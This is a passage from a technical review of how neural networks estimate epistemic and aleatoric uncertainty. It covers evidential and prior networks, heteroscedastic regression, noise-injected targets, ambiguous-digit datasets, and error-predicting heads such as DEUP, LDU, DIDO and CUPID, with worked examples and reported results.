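where e_y is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The first term is the average Brier score of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. The second is a regulariser that pulls the output on every training input towards the flat distribution, with weight λ. The usual epistemic score is the vacuity, K/α₀ for K classes. This is 1 for (1, 1, 1) and 0.03 for both (100, 1, 1) and (34, 34, 34). The weight has no standard value. *probly* uses a final λ of 1.0 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for ImageNet.

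*Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) applies the idea to numerical predictions and presents training without outliers as an advantage over prior networks. On unfamiliar driving images, its model's uncertainty rose about as much as that of the established methods tested alongside it. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) similarly calls high uncertainty away from the training data "an intentional design choice" that arises from the flat prior and the regulariser.

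The loss does not guarantee a flat distribution on outliers, because the regulariser acts only on training inputs. Far from the data, the raw outputs of a ReLU network change at constant rates, as in the proof by Hein and colleagues. With α_k = exp(z_k) + 1, a single rising output makes the precision grow without limit. The prediction approaches the flat distribution only if all the outputs fall.

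Generative variants generate outliers for training instead of requiring a collected set. *Multidimensional Uncertainty-Aware Evidential Neural Networks* (Hu, Ou and colleagues, 2020) trains an evidential network together with a GAN so that the network's vacuity is high on OOD samples. It also measures "dissonance", the uncertainty that comes from conflicting evidence, which is high for (34, 34, 34) and low for (1, 1, 1). In the paper's experiments, measuring dissonance helped distinguish OOD inputs from familiar inputs on the boundary between classes. *Knowledge from Uncertainty in Evidential Deep Learning* (Davies, Cerutti and colleagues, 2023) attributes evidential deep learning's mixing of vacuity and dissonance to the lack of OOD samples in its training.

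### Why single labels leave the spread open

Class labels carry information about the mean of a distribution over probabilities but not about its spread. Coin tosses have the same limitation. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a coin is fair, and another believes that it has either two heads or two tails, with even odds. Both expect heads with a probability of one half, so if a loss compares a stated belief with the result of one toss, both expect the same loss from stating any given belief. No such loss can therefore make each forecaster's own belief the uniquely best one to state.

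More data of the same kind would not help. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022), Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that estimating a distribution over probabilities would take a sample of different probabilities for the same input. No such sample can exist, because each input has only one true set of class probabilities. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), they prove that no loss in two broad classes always rewards an honest report of epistemic uncertainty. They conclude that a distribution over probabilities needs a prior, which then influences how much uncertainty the distribution expresses.

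The spread depends on the loss. If the loss applies to the average prediction, Dirichlet parameters of (1, 1) and (100, 100) are equally good for a fair coin. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) trained 40 networks with such a loss on the same 1,000 examples from different random starts, and the parameters varied widely between runs.

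If the loss is instead an average over draws, as in evidential deep learning, the spread collapses. For a coin with probability of heads θ and an outcome y of 0 or 1, the average squared error is

E[(θ − y)²] = (E[θ] − y)² + Var(θ)

Any spread in the predicted distribution adds its full variance to the loss, so the loss is lowest when the spread is zero. After two heads in four tosses, the model with the lowest loss is completely certain that the coin is fair. In experiments by Jürgens and colleagues, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes over the data.

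A regulariser prevents the collapse, but its weight then determines the spread. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive the exact optimum for the logarithmic loss:

α_k(x) = 1 + η_k(x)/λ

Here η_k(x) is the true probability of class k. For a fair coin, λ = 0.1 gives parameters of (6, 6) and a standard deviation of 0.14, while λ = 0.01 gives (51, 51) and 0.05. The formula does not include the number of tosses. With the squared error of the original evidential method, the optimum has no simple formula, but it does not depend on the amount of data either. When Shen and colleagues trained several such methods on increasing amounts of real data, accuracy rose but the average epistemic estimate on test inputs stayed almost constant. The aleatoric estimate changed with λ, although it should depend only on the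 data.

Jürgens and colleagues call the regulariser an "uncertainty budget" because λ fixes the total epistemic uncertainty over all training inputs. They compare evidential networks against the spread of an ordinary network's predictions when it is retrained on many fresh datasets of the same size. They estimated this spread with 100 retrainings on a small synthetic two-class problem. The evidential networks' intervals differed substantially from this spread, especially where there were no data, and changing λ did not bring them much closer.

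The 2022 paper is the weakest part of this case. Shen and colleagues found that its proofs wrongly set the differential entropy of a single point to 0 instead of minus infinity. Its coin simulation doesn't fully support its argument either. The spread shrank as the number of tosses grew, and 100 tosses with λ = 1 gave the same entropy as 1,000 tosses with λ = 10 (8.19 in both cases). This suggests that the simulation applied the penalty once to the whole dataset instead of once per toss, which makes the loss behave much like ordinary Bayesian updating. Shen and colleagues' formula doesn't depend on the proofs or the simulation.

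### Which objections apply to outlier-trained models

Prior networks avoid some of these problems because their targets have a definite spread, so the loss determines the precision and the optimum does not collapse to a point. The budget theorem does not cover them, since it concerns a regulariser on training inputs, not a separate loss on outliers.

But the objection about sample size applies fully to these classifiers too. On training inputs far from any outlier, a reverse-KL prior network with β = 100 has the same optimum as an evidential network with the logarithmic loss and λ = 0.01. In both cases the researcher sets the spread of the Dirichlet by choosing β or λ, and a hundred times more data would not change it.

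Where outliers overlap with the training data, reverse KL also averages in their flat targets. If both loss terms have equal weight, the ideal parameters become

α_k(x) = 1 + β · r(x) · η_k(x)

where r(x) is again the probability that x comes from the training distribution and not from the outliers. The precision is K + β · r(x), so it is the density-ratio score on a different scale. In the earlier example with normal distributions and noise of 0.5, three classes and β = 99 would give a precision of 55 at x = 0 and 11 at x = 5. The Dirichlet does solve the coin problem, because η affects the mean and r affects the precision, though like any density ratio the precision does not measure error.

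### When a ranking is enough

Jürgens and colleagues themselves offer the best defence of these methods. OOD detection and active learning need only relative values, so an epistemic estimate can be useful even if its absolute value is not meaningful. In the example above, setting β = 999 would change the precisions to 530 and 87 but keep their order. Shen and colleagues reach a similar view. They show that these losses closely resemble energy-based OOD detection, with the log precision as the negative energy, and recommend using the methods as efficient OOD detectors rather than as measurements of epistemic uncertainty.

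Some uses depend on the size of the epistemic part as well as its ranking. For example, a laboratory might keep labelling examples of an ambiguous class until the epistemic part falls below 0.005 nats. With targets that average to (34, 34, 34), the ideal value stays at 0.010, so the laboratory would never reach its threshold. With β = 999, the ideal value is about 0.001 from the start, so the laboratory might not label any examples.

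A good ranking is not certain either, as the poor results of evidential models in *probly* showed. In tests by Shen and colleagues, a prior network trained with outliers had no clear advantage over methods that used no outliers, and its results were sensitive to architecture.

Recent papers still disagree about using evidential learning. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on ranked results, accepts that its loss has no proper optimum for the spread. It uses evidential learning as a heuristic anyway, with an entropy regulariser and early stopping to prevent collapse. This is reasonable if someone checks the resulting ranking, but the spread then also depends on when training stops. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the objection that many of these losses do not ensure that epistemic uncertainty falls with more data. *Can we trust our models?*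 (2026) reports that evidential learning is unsuitable for properly quantifying epistemic uncertainty and proposes "epistemic calibration" as a test for any model that outputs a distribution over probabilities.

Another criticism is that the Dirichlet itself is too rigid. Once its mean is fixed, only its precision can change its spread. Suppose the members of an ensemble all give class 3 a probability of one third but disagree about how to divide the rest between classes 1 and 2. No Dirichlet can represent this, because it would also spread the probability of class 3. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) makes this criticism and notes that real networks rarely produce Dirichlet-shaped distributions. *Possibilistic Predictive Uncertainty for Deep Learning* (2026) keeps the Dirichlet but derives a new training objective from possibility theory, an alternative to probability for representing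 incomplete knowledge.

Shen and colleagues propose replacing the hand-set target with a measured one. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train a single network to output a Dirichlet that fits the spread of their predictions. Forward KL is appropriate for this because each training input comes with a real sample of class probabilities. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the method was among the best at both OOD detection and error detection, and its epistemic estimate did not have the evidential methods' problem with sample size. The drawback is that it requires training all the other networks first.

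## Using injected noise to teach aleatoric uncertainty

Adding noise to a dataset can also provide training targets for aleatoric uncertainty, because researchers know exactly how much noise they added and can train a model to predict that amount. The standard method doesn't need these targets, but it has several weaknesses that a known noise level might fix.

### Learning a variance by maximum likelihood

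Kendall and Gal's loss divides each squared residual by the predicted variance σ̂²(x) and adds a penalty that grows with that variance. Apart from a constant, it is the negative log-likelihood of a normal distribution. In practice, the network outputs log σ̂²(x), which keeps the variance positive and avoids division by zero. *CUPID* (2026), which adds uncertainty outputs to an existing model, still trains its aleatoric output with this loss. The noise doesn't have to be normal. Zheng, Dewil and Arias (2026) point out in *Self-Supervised Uncertainty Estimation For Super-Resolution of Satellite Images* that the loss is lowest at the true mean and variance whatever the shape of the distribution.

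When a large network fits its training examples perfectly, the residuals are zero and the loss keeps falling as the variance shrinks towards zero. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (2023) describes the objective as completely unstable in this case.

The loss can also make the predictions worse, because it divides each example's gradient with respect to the mean by the predicted variance. Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network on the curve 0.4 sin(2πx) with a noise standard deviation of only 0.01. Where the network still predicts a flat line, the average squared residual is about 0.08, and the predicted variance rises to match it. Where the fit is already good, the variance falls to 0.0001. The squared errors in the badly fitted region therefore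 get 800 times less weight, and the poor fit is counted as noise. After ten million updates the network still had not fitted the whole curve, while a network trained on squared error needed only 100,000.

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy is to multiply each example's loss by σ̂²(x) raised to a power β. With β = 0 this is the original loss, and with β = 1 the mean is trained as it would be with squared error. They found that β = 0.5 usually gave the best trade-off. *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks* (2022) proposes the sensible minimum standard that adding a variance output should not make the mean less accurate.

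In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) mostly did not see the second problem when they trained until the mean converged, but they did see variances shrink to nearly zero. Their method freezes a trained network and fits the variance on held-out data, using features from several layers. It includes earlier layers because a network trained only to predict the mean may discard information about the noise. On one energy property of small molecules, the method had a better negative log-likelihood than the best network that learned the mean and variance together (−3.46 versus −2.98, where lower is better), but it did worse on polarizability (−1.04 versus −1.40).

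Held-out data prevent the collapse, but the variance output still counts the model's own mistakes as aleatoric.

### Noise added to the labels

The simplest way to create a known noise level is to add random errors to the labels. On the line with the noisy stretch, the readings between x = 0 and x = 2 already have a noise variance of 0.25. If a researcher adds errors with a variance of 1 there, the correct aleatoric variance becomes 1.25, so a target of 1 is too low. The injected variance is the right target only if the original labels were exact, as they can be in a simulation.

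The amount of noise must also depend on something in the model's input x. Suppose the researcher adds noise with a variance of 1 to a random half of the readings, and sets the target to 1 for those readings and 0 for the rest. Nothing in x indicates which readings received noise, so a model trained with squared error learns to output 0.5 everywhere.

Noisy labels also increase epistemic uncertainty. For example, raising the noise variance from 0.25 to 1.25 makes the variance of an average of 100 readings five times larger. *When Misalignment Becomes Supervision* (2026) describes a similar effect in networks that generate CT scans from other medical images. The training pairs are never perfectly aligned, and the paper argues that different networks can learn slightly different solutions from these errors. Disagreement between the networks, which people usually interpret as epistemic uncertainty,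 would then partly reflect label noise.

### How noise on an input creates both kinds

Noise on the inputs is harder to interpret. Let x be normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the correct answer be y = x. The model receives only x̃ = x + ε, where the noise ε has variance 0.25.

The best prediction is not x̃. Large values of x̃ are often large partly because of the noise, so the best predictor shrinks them towards zero. For normal distributions, the right factor is the variance of x divided by the variance of x̃, which is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The best prediction is therefore 0.8x̃, and its error variance is

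1 · 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.20

No amount of data can reduce this, because x̃ does not determine x. It is aleatoric uncertainty for a model that sees only x̃.

A model trained on clean data has learned to return its input unchanged. If it receives x̃, its error is the noise itself, with a variance of 0.25. The extra 0.05 comes from predicting x̃ instead of 0.8x̃, and retraining on noisy inputs would remove it, so it is epistemic. At a particular input, this extra error is (0.2x̃)²:

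| Noisy input x̃ | Aleatoric part | Extra error without retraining | Total expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| Average over all inputs | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

A single perturbation therefore creates both kinds of uncertainty. The noise variance, 0.25, is too high a target for the aleatoric part at every input. On average it matches the unchanged model's total error, but it is lower than that error at x̃ = 3 and higher at x̃ = 0.

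Stronger noise makes the mismatch worse. With a noise variance of 4, the best predictor's error variance is only 0.80, and it can never exceed 1 because always guessing 0 gives an error variance of 1. The aleatoric variance also depends on how y relates to x. With the original noise, it is 9 × 0.20 = 1.8 if y = 3x, far above the noise variance, and zero if y does not depend on x.

The same operation can therefore support opposite labels, since Hafner and colleagues used noisy inputs to teach epistemic uncertainty.

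### Calculating the target

When the noise distribution is known, one can calculate the correct aleatoric variance instead of assuming that it equals the noise variance. *Uncertainty in a Single Pass* (2026) gives the two standard formulas for normal noise with variance v. In one dimension they are

mean of x given x̃ = x̃ + v · (log p)′(x̃)

variance of x given x̃ = v · (1 + v · (log p)″(x̃))

where p is the density of the noisy inputs and the primes mark first and second derivatives. In the example, p is a normal density with variance 1.25, so the first derivative is −0.8x̃ and the second is −0.8. The formulas give 0.8x̃ and 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.20, as before.

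*On the Posterior Distribution in Denoising* (2023) uses an equivalent result to obtain uncertainty from an already trained denoiser, a network that removes noise from images. The error variance of the best denoiser is the noise variance times the denoiser's derivative, here 0.25 × 0.8. The rule works only if the network is close to the best denoiser. Applied to the unchanged model, whose derivative is 1, it gives 0.25. The rule can also take a lot of computation for images, because the exact variances require one derivative calculation per pixel value. *Is your uncertainty map wrong, or is its target?* (2026) computed all 12,288 variances for a 64 × 64 colour image.

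Simulation can replace the formulas. *Improved denoising diffusion probabilistic models with efficient non-diagonal covariance modeling* (2026) notes that pairs of clean and noisy examples are enough to learn both quantities by least squares. A network first learns to predict x from x̃, and a second output then learns to predict the squared residual. In the example, the prediction approaches 0.8x̃ and the second output approaches 0.20. If the unchanged model makes the prediction instead, the second output learns the total error, shown in the last column of the table.

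Zheng and colleagues use a known noise level without any clean examples. Their network combines several noisy, low-resolution satellite pictures of the same scene into a sharper one. During training, they hold back one picture as the target, estimate its noise variance R from a model of the sensor, and replace σ̂² in the likelihood loss with σ̂² + R.

In the one-dimensional example, suppose the network is given one noisy copy of x and must predict another, with independent noise of variance 0.25. The error of the best prediction has variance 0.20 + 0.25 = 0.45. The loss already accounts for the 0.25, so the network learns the remaining 0.20. On synthetic satellite images, the resulting uncertainty was about as well calibrated as that of a network trained on clean images. The method depends on an accurate noise model because any error in R carries over directly to the learned variance.

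### Repeated scans through a fixed network

Wang (2026), in *PEEL*, measures how much realistic noise changes a network's output and uses this as the aleatoric target. The application is computed tomography (CT), where the physics of the noise is well understood. The method starts from evidential regression, whose likelihood determines the total variance of a prediction but not how much of it is aleatoric. The measured target supplies the missing information:

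1. Train a network to turn noisy scans into clean images and to report a total variance for each pixel. Then freeze it.
2. For each training object and X-ray dose, simulate 32 more scans with fresh noise and run them through the frozen network.
3. Calculate the variance of the 32 outputs at every pixel.
4. Train a small uncertainty head on the frozen network's features to predict this variance from a single scan.
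5. Subtract the head's output from the total variance to get the epistemic part.

Wang trained on 100 random objects made of ellipses, using images of 32 × 32 pixels and five doses. On 30 new objects, he compared the head's output with the variance over 400 fresh scans. The rank correlation across pixels was 0.832 at the lowest dose and rose steadily to 0.951 at the highest. The absolute values were less accurate, typically off by a factor of 1.6 to 2.6, depending on the dose. At least 98.8% of pixels had an aleatoric estimate below the total variance, so the subtraction almost always gave a positive number.

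These results come from one training run and from tests on simulated objects similar to those used in training. There was no reference value for the epistemic uncertainty.

The target is also flawed because the spread of a network's outputs is not the same as its error. In the example above, the best predictor returns 0.8x̃. For a fixed x, fresh noise makes this output vary with a variance of 0.8² × 0.25 = 0.16, which is less than the true aleatoric variance of 0.20. The other 0.04 comes from the shrinkage towards zero, which shifts the prediction in the same direction in every repeat. Subtracting 0.16 from a correct total of 0.20 would label this 0.04 as epistemic, even though no further training could remove it. In the extreme case, a network that ignored the scan and always returned the same image would have an aleatoric target of zero.

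### Synthetic tasks with a known noise variance

*Decoupled PFNs* avoids this problem by generating whole datasets in which both the clean answer and the noise variance are known. A prior-fitted network (PFN) learns from many small synthetic datasets. Given a new dataset and a query input, it then predicts the answer without further training.

An ordinary PFN learns only to predict noisy answers. Like any model trained on one answer per input, it cannot learn to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. The paper proves that even a perfect prediction does not determine how much of the uncertainty is of each kind.

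Each synthetic task has 1 to 16 input variables and 25 to 256 data points. The generator draws a clean function, then a base noise standard deviation between 0.03 and 0.12. In 80% of tasks, the noise also varies with one of the inputs. The network receives only noisy data but is trained to predict the noisy answer, the clean answer and the logarithm of the noise variance at each query. The spread of its prediction for the clean answer is the estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

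The logarithm makes the aleatoric estimate too low where the network is unsure about the noise. If noise variances of 0.01 and 1 are equally plausible for a query, the best output is their geometric mean, 0.1, which is below their ordinary average of 0.505.

The researchers fine-tuned two existing networks for tabular data, TabICL and TabPFN, and compared them with controls trained on the same synthetic tasks with only the noisy answers as targets. One test was to tune the settings of other learning algorithms when every trial gives a noisy score. Among eight methods on eight such problems, the TabICL version had the best average rank, 2.50, while its control had 3.62. On five standard mathematical functions, the TabPFN version had the best average rank, 2.60, but its control was close behind at 2.80.

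The advantage was not consistent. In a wider comparison of 22 methods on the eight settings problems, the TabPFN version ranked below its control, with a rank of 13.38 against 11.88. The TabICL version also ranked below its control, at 11.38 against 9.00, when both used a different rule for choosing the next trial. In active learning, the new targets reduced the root mean squared error in seven of ten comparisons, but often by very little. On California house prices, for example, the error fell from 0.4783 to 0.4772.

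These tests measure whether the split helps with choosing what to try next, but they do not check the predicted noise variance against repeated measurements on real data. In six of the eight settings problems, the researchers also added noise that varied with the input, much like the noise in the training tasks. Real noise may differ, and the paper does not establish when the training assumptions hold for it.

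### Ambiguous images made by blending classes

For classifiers, researchers can create aleatoric uncertainty by making inputs that fit more than one class. *Var-JEPA* (2026) blends each handwritten digit with an image of random static and records the proportion of static as a measure of uncertainty. But a digit can contain static without being ambiguous. If the strokes are white (1) and the background is black (0), a blend with 40% static has stroke pixels between 0.6 and 1 and background pixels between 0 and 0.4. These ranges do not overlap, so the digit is fully recoverable. Any extra errors the classifier makes at this level are epistemic, because they come from its lack of experience with static.

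Blending two digits comes closer to real ambiguity. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) introduced Ambiguous-MNIST, a dataset made with a network that compresses digit images into short codes and decodes them. Decoding a mixture of two codes gives an image somewhere between the two digits. The labels are drawn at random from the class probabilities of an ensemble of ordinary digit classifiers, so they reflect the classifiers' uncertainty, whatever its source.

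Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, call an input truly ambiguous only if more than one class has a nonzero probability of being correct. A classifier can also be unsure about a clear image. They inspected the 300 standard test digits with the highest predictive entropy and considered only 18 potentially ambiguous. They also call it circular to test uncertainty methods on Ambiguous-MNIST, because its images were selected using an uncertainty score.

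Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, checked the synthetic labels against the judgements of 480 people. About six people judged each image, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. The most common human answer differed from the original label for about 33% of the Ambiguous-MNIST images and about 3% of ordinary digits. People disagreed on 80.5% of the blended images, so the blending did create ambiguity, but often not the ambiguity given by the synthetic labels.

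Networks learned the synthetic labels easily. On blended images that people disagreed about, a small network trained on these labels matched 88% of them, while one trained on the human answers matched 59%. But the network trained on synthetic labels did not reproduce human uncertainty. Low error on synthetic labels is therefore weak evidence of a good aleatoric estimate.

### Training on human disagreement

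The correlations quoted earlier from *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* come from a test on restaurant reviews. Each is the rank correlation between the model's aleatoric estimate and the share of annotators who chose "unknown" when rating a restaurant's food, service, ambiance or noise level, the same aspects the model rates.

| Source of the aleatoric estimate | Correlation |
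|---|---|
| Separate output trained on the "unknown" labels | 0.785 |
| Variance output trained by likelihood, without these labels | 0.523 |
| Entropy-based output, without these labels | 0.412 |
| No aleatoric output; disagreement among the model's five prediction heads | 0.356 |

The last row is the paper's "proxy only" baseline. The comparison shows that disagreement between parts of a model is a poor substitute for disagreement between people, and that likelihood training makes up some of the difference without extra labels. It does not test noise-based targets, because the baseline involves no injected noise.

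The output in the first row also has an advantage because its training labels are of the same kind as those used to score it. But human labels do not guarantee a good estimate. With the same method, the correlation on a dataset of hateful posts was 0.445, compared with 0.271 without an aleatoric output. On a dataset with 28 emotions, it was 0.198, compared with 0.118. Part of the high score on restaurant reviews may come from an easy cue, since annotators have little choice but to answer "unknown" when a review never mentions the noise level.

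## Uncertainty heads trained on a fixed model's errors under perturbation

Researchers can train an uncertainty head to predict a trained model's measured error on perturbed inputs. This requires the correct answer for each input but no uncertainty labels. If the model still gets a perturbed input right, the target is low, whereas a hand-set target would depend only on how the researcher made the input.

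### From a perturbed input to a target

The full procedure has four steps:

1. Train the main model on its task and freeze its parameters, so that its errors stop changing.
2. Take a labelled example (x, y) and perturb x in a way that leaves y correct. Call the result x̃.
3. Run the frozen model f̂ on x̃ and compute its loss, ℓ(y, f̂(x̃)).
4. Train the head to predict this loss, either from x̃ or from the frozen model's internal features.

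If e(x̃) is the head's output, the usual objective is

E[(e(x̃) − ℓ(y, f̂(x̃)))²]

which is lowest when e(x̃) equals the average loss at x̃. For regression with squared error, this is the noise variance plus the model's own squared error, which a density ratio leaves out. The head learns only the total, so separating the two parts takes a further step.

An uncertainty head can learn total uncertainty from one observed loss per example, because training with squared error teaches it to predict the mean of its targets, which here is the fixed model's average loss. Class labels are enough to determine that average, but not the spread of a Dirichlet distribution.

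Step 2 limits the choice of perturbation, because the original label must still be correct afterward. A slightly blurred photo of a truck still shows a truck, but moving a point along a curve usually changes the correct answer. If the curve rises with a slope of 2 and a reading moves from x = 5.9 to x = 6.9 but keeps its label, even a perfect model has a squared error of about 4. The gap has no labels of its own, so nobody can measure the model's errors there.

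### Too few errors on the training data

The easiest source of labelled examples is the model's own training set, but a flexible model makes almost no mistakes on it. Suppose a classifier gets 99.9% of its 50,000 training images right but only 94% of new ones. A head trained on the training images has only 50 mistakes to learn from, and it learns an average error rate of 0.1%, which is 60 times too low for new images.

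Perturbing the training images produces more errors, but only of the kinds caused by the perturbations the researcher chose. A head trained on errors under blur learns which images the main model gets wrong when they are blurred, and these may not be the ones it gets wrong at night. Held-out data avoid this problem for ordinary inputs, but they use up labelled examples that could have trained the main model. Some methods instead rescale or sort the small training errors to make the differences between them visible.

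### Predicting the total error and subtracting the noise

Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, use held-out errors. They define epistemic uncertainty as regret, the excess of a model's expected loss over that of the best possible predictor. Their estimate is

u(x) = e(x) − a(x)

where e(x) is the predicted total error and a(x) is an estimate of the aleatoric part. For example, if a classifier gives heads a probability of 0.9 for a fair coin, its expected logarithmic loss is 1.20. The best possible loss is 0.69, so the epistemic part is 0.51.

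This definition includes errors that an ensemble fails to detect because all its members make them. In one demonstration, a Gaussian process's predicted uncertainty fell almost to zero everywhere after it received five extra readings, even though its earlier error bars around those readings had been far too narrow. An error predictor trained on the errors at those readings gave more reasonable uncertainty estimates.

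The term a(x) is the hardest to estimate. It is zero if the data contain no noise. If repeated measurements at the same input are available, their variance provides it. Otherwise Lahlou and colleagues set a(x) to zero and treat the total error as a cautious upper estimate, which still ranks inputs sensibly if the noise varies little between them.

A variance output trained by likelihood is a poor substitute because it also includes the model's errors. In Seitzer and colleagues' sine-curve example, the predicted variance rose to match the squared error wherever the network still predicted a flat line. In those regions, u(x) would be close to zero even though nearly all of the error was epistemic.

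When data are too scarce for a held-out set, the method splits them into several groups, trains a temporary model on all but one group, and records its errors on the group left out. For image classification, it splits the data by class. With five groups of two CIFAR-10 classes, for instance, a temporary model would train on eight classes and be tested on the other two. The error predictor therefore learns from unfamiliar images without added noise or outliers from outside the dataset.

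The uncertainty estimator can also take inputs besides the image. In this test, they included an estimate of the training density and the variance from another uncertainty method, so the estimator partly learns to convert existing scores into an expected error.

Lahlou and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on photos of house numbers. The classifier had a separate yes-or-no output for each class, so the correct answer for a house number was "no" for all ten classes, and the classifier's error was easy to compute. They left out the aleatoric term. DEUP's predicted error had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual error, compared with 0.381 for a deep ensemble and 0.287 for dropout. For OOD detection, DEUP and the deep ensemble both had an AUROC of 0.933. Training directly on errors modestly improved the ranking by error and took about as much compute as training an ensemble of five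 networks.

The method suits active learning because each newly labelled input is a held-out example for the current model. On a ten-dimensional function with many local peaks, a search guided by DEUP consistently found the highest peak in three runs, while one guided by a Gaussian process got stuck on lower peaks.

### Rescaling the errors within a batch

Franchi, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Latent Discriminant Deterministic Uncertainty*, train the uncertainty head together with the main network, so the model is not fixed. Their method, LDU, compares an image's features with a set of learned reference vectors called prototypes. The main prediction and the uncertainty head both use the resulting similarities. The training objective is

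L = L_task + λ(L_unc + L_dis + L_entrop)

L_unc is the cross-entropy between the head's output and the task loss, after rescaling the losses in each batch so that the smallest becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1. L_dis pushes the prototypes apart, and L_entrop keeps an image from matching only one of them.

The rescaling makes tiny errors usable as training targets. Losses of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 become targets of 0, 0.5 and 1. But if the third loss is 1.001, the second target drops to 0.001, even though the second loss hasn't changed. The output can rank inputs but does not measure the size of an error.

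Franchi and colleagues also worried that the head might learn only where the classes overlap. This happened on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, where the uncertain region lay between the classes after ordinary training. They then created outliers by adding noise to the data and trained only the head on them, after which the uncertain region surrounded the data. The same head can therefore mark either the overlap between classes or the area outside the data, depending on its last training set.

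LDU used this second stage only on the toy data and did not need it for the image tests, so the image results do not test the use of synthesised outliers. With 128 prototypes, LDU distinguished CIFAR-10 images from house numbers with an AUROC of 0.872, compared with 0.851 for a deep ensemble and 0.803 for an ordinary classifier. With 32 prototypes, its AUROC was only 0.813. When labelling every pixel of a street scene, LDU took 14 milliseconds per image, the same as the ordinary network, while the ensemble took 56.

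### Sorting the errors into bins

*Discretization-Induced Dirichlet Posterior for Robust Uncertainty Quantification on Regression* (Yu, Franchi and colleagues, 2023) keeps the main regression model fixed. Its method, DIDO, is designed to stop a few huge training errors from dominating the uncertainty head's training. It sorts the errors and divides them into K bins, each holding the same number of errors. If the errors are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 2 and 50 and there are four bins, the last bin contains 2 and 50, so the head receives the same target for both.

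The head outputs a Dirichlet distribution over the bins, with parameters α_k that sum to α₀. For an example whose error falls in bin b, the loss is

ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_b) + λ · D_KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1))

where ψ is the digamma function, the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. The first two terms are the average logarithmic loss of probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet. The epistemic estimate is K/α₀. A second head, trained by likelihood, estimates the aleatoric part.

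The head is trained on errors, but its epistemic estimate measures how much evidence it has about the size of the error, not the size itself. With four bins, the parameters (9, 1, 1, 1) predict a small error and (1, 1, 1, 9) a large one, but both give an estimate of 0.33. The formula that Shen and colleagues derived for this type of loss implies that the ideal α₀ is K + 1/λ at every training input. Any differences in α₀ between inputs must therefore come from how the network fits the data and extrapolates beyond them.

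DIDO extrapolates well in many tests, even though its training uses no OOD or corrupted images. Yu and colleagues applied it to a network that estimates people's ages from photos of their faces. DIDO separated the faces from CIFAR-10 images, house numbers, digits and clothing with an AUROC of 1.00 after rounding. But on photos of pets its AUROC was only 0.559, while the aleatoric head reached 0.829. The researchers suggest that pets have features similar to those of human faces, and that these features register as evidence in the DIDO head.

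The second task was to estimate distances in driving scenes. The training data include no distances for the sky, so the researchers treated sky pixels as unfamiliar. DIDO distinguished these from pixels with known distances at an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.935 for a deep ensemble. Under the strongest of five levels of blur, noise and other corruptions, the AUROCs were 0.985 and 0.922. The score can therefore identify unfamiliar regions, but this test doesn't measure how well it ranks distance errors, because the sky has no measured distances to compare with.

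### Changing features without changing the answer

*CUPID* perturbs a fixed model's internal features and uses the change in its output as the epistemic estimate. At one layer, a small extra network replaces the features m with altered features m′. The rest of the fixed model turns m into the original prediction ŷ and m′ into a new prediction ŷ′. The extra network's epistemic loss is

‖ŷ − ŷ′‖₁ − λ₁‖m′ − m‖₁

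where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. It rewards large changes to the features that leave the prediction as it was. The epistemic estimate for a new input is ‖ŷ − ŷ′‖₁. No correct answers enter this part of the training, and the extra network sees only ordinary training inputs.

Suppose the rest of the model computes m₁ + max(0, m₂), and m₂ is close to −3 for all training inputs. The extra network can raise m₂ by 2 on these inputs without changing the output. If it does the same for an unfamiliar input with m₂ = 1, the output rises by 2. The uncertainty estimate is therefore high, even though the original prediction might be correct.

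The table gives AUROC values for *CUPID*'s two estimates and for the best other method in each test. The networks classify eye photos for signs of glaucoma, or photos of skin lesions.

| Test | Epistemic | Aleatoric | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on glaucoma photos | 0.769 | 0.870 | 0.829 |
| Mistakes on skin lesions | 0.855 | 0.769 | 0.846 |
| OOD: eye photos from PAPILA | 0.877 | 0.379 | 0.733 |
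| OOD: eye photos from ACRIMA | 0.978 | 0.717 | 0.941 |
| OOD: CIFAR-10 images | 0.898 | 0.983 | 0.978 |

In each test, one of the two estimates beats every other method, but the winning estimate differs between tests. The paper concludes that noise dominates in the glaucoma data and missing knowledge in the skin data. Without an independent measurement of the noise, this is a guess based on which estimate worked. Users also have no clear way to choose between the estimates, and on PAPILA the wrong one performs worse than chance.

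Removing the reward for large feature changes had a limited effect, lowering the epistemic AUROC from 0.877 to 0.839 on PAPILA and from 0.978 to 0.977 on ACRIMA. Training the epistemic part without the aleatoric one lowered the PAPILA AUROC more, to 0.771.

### Robots with misleading examples

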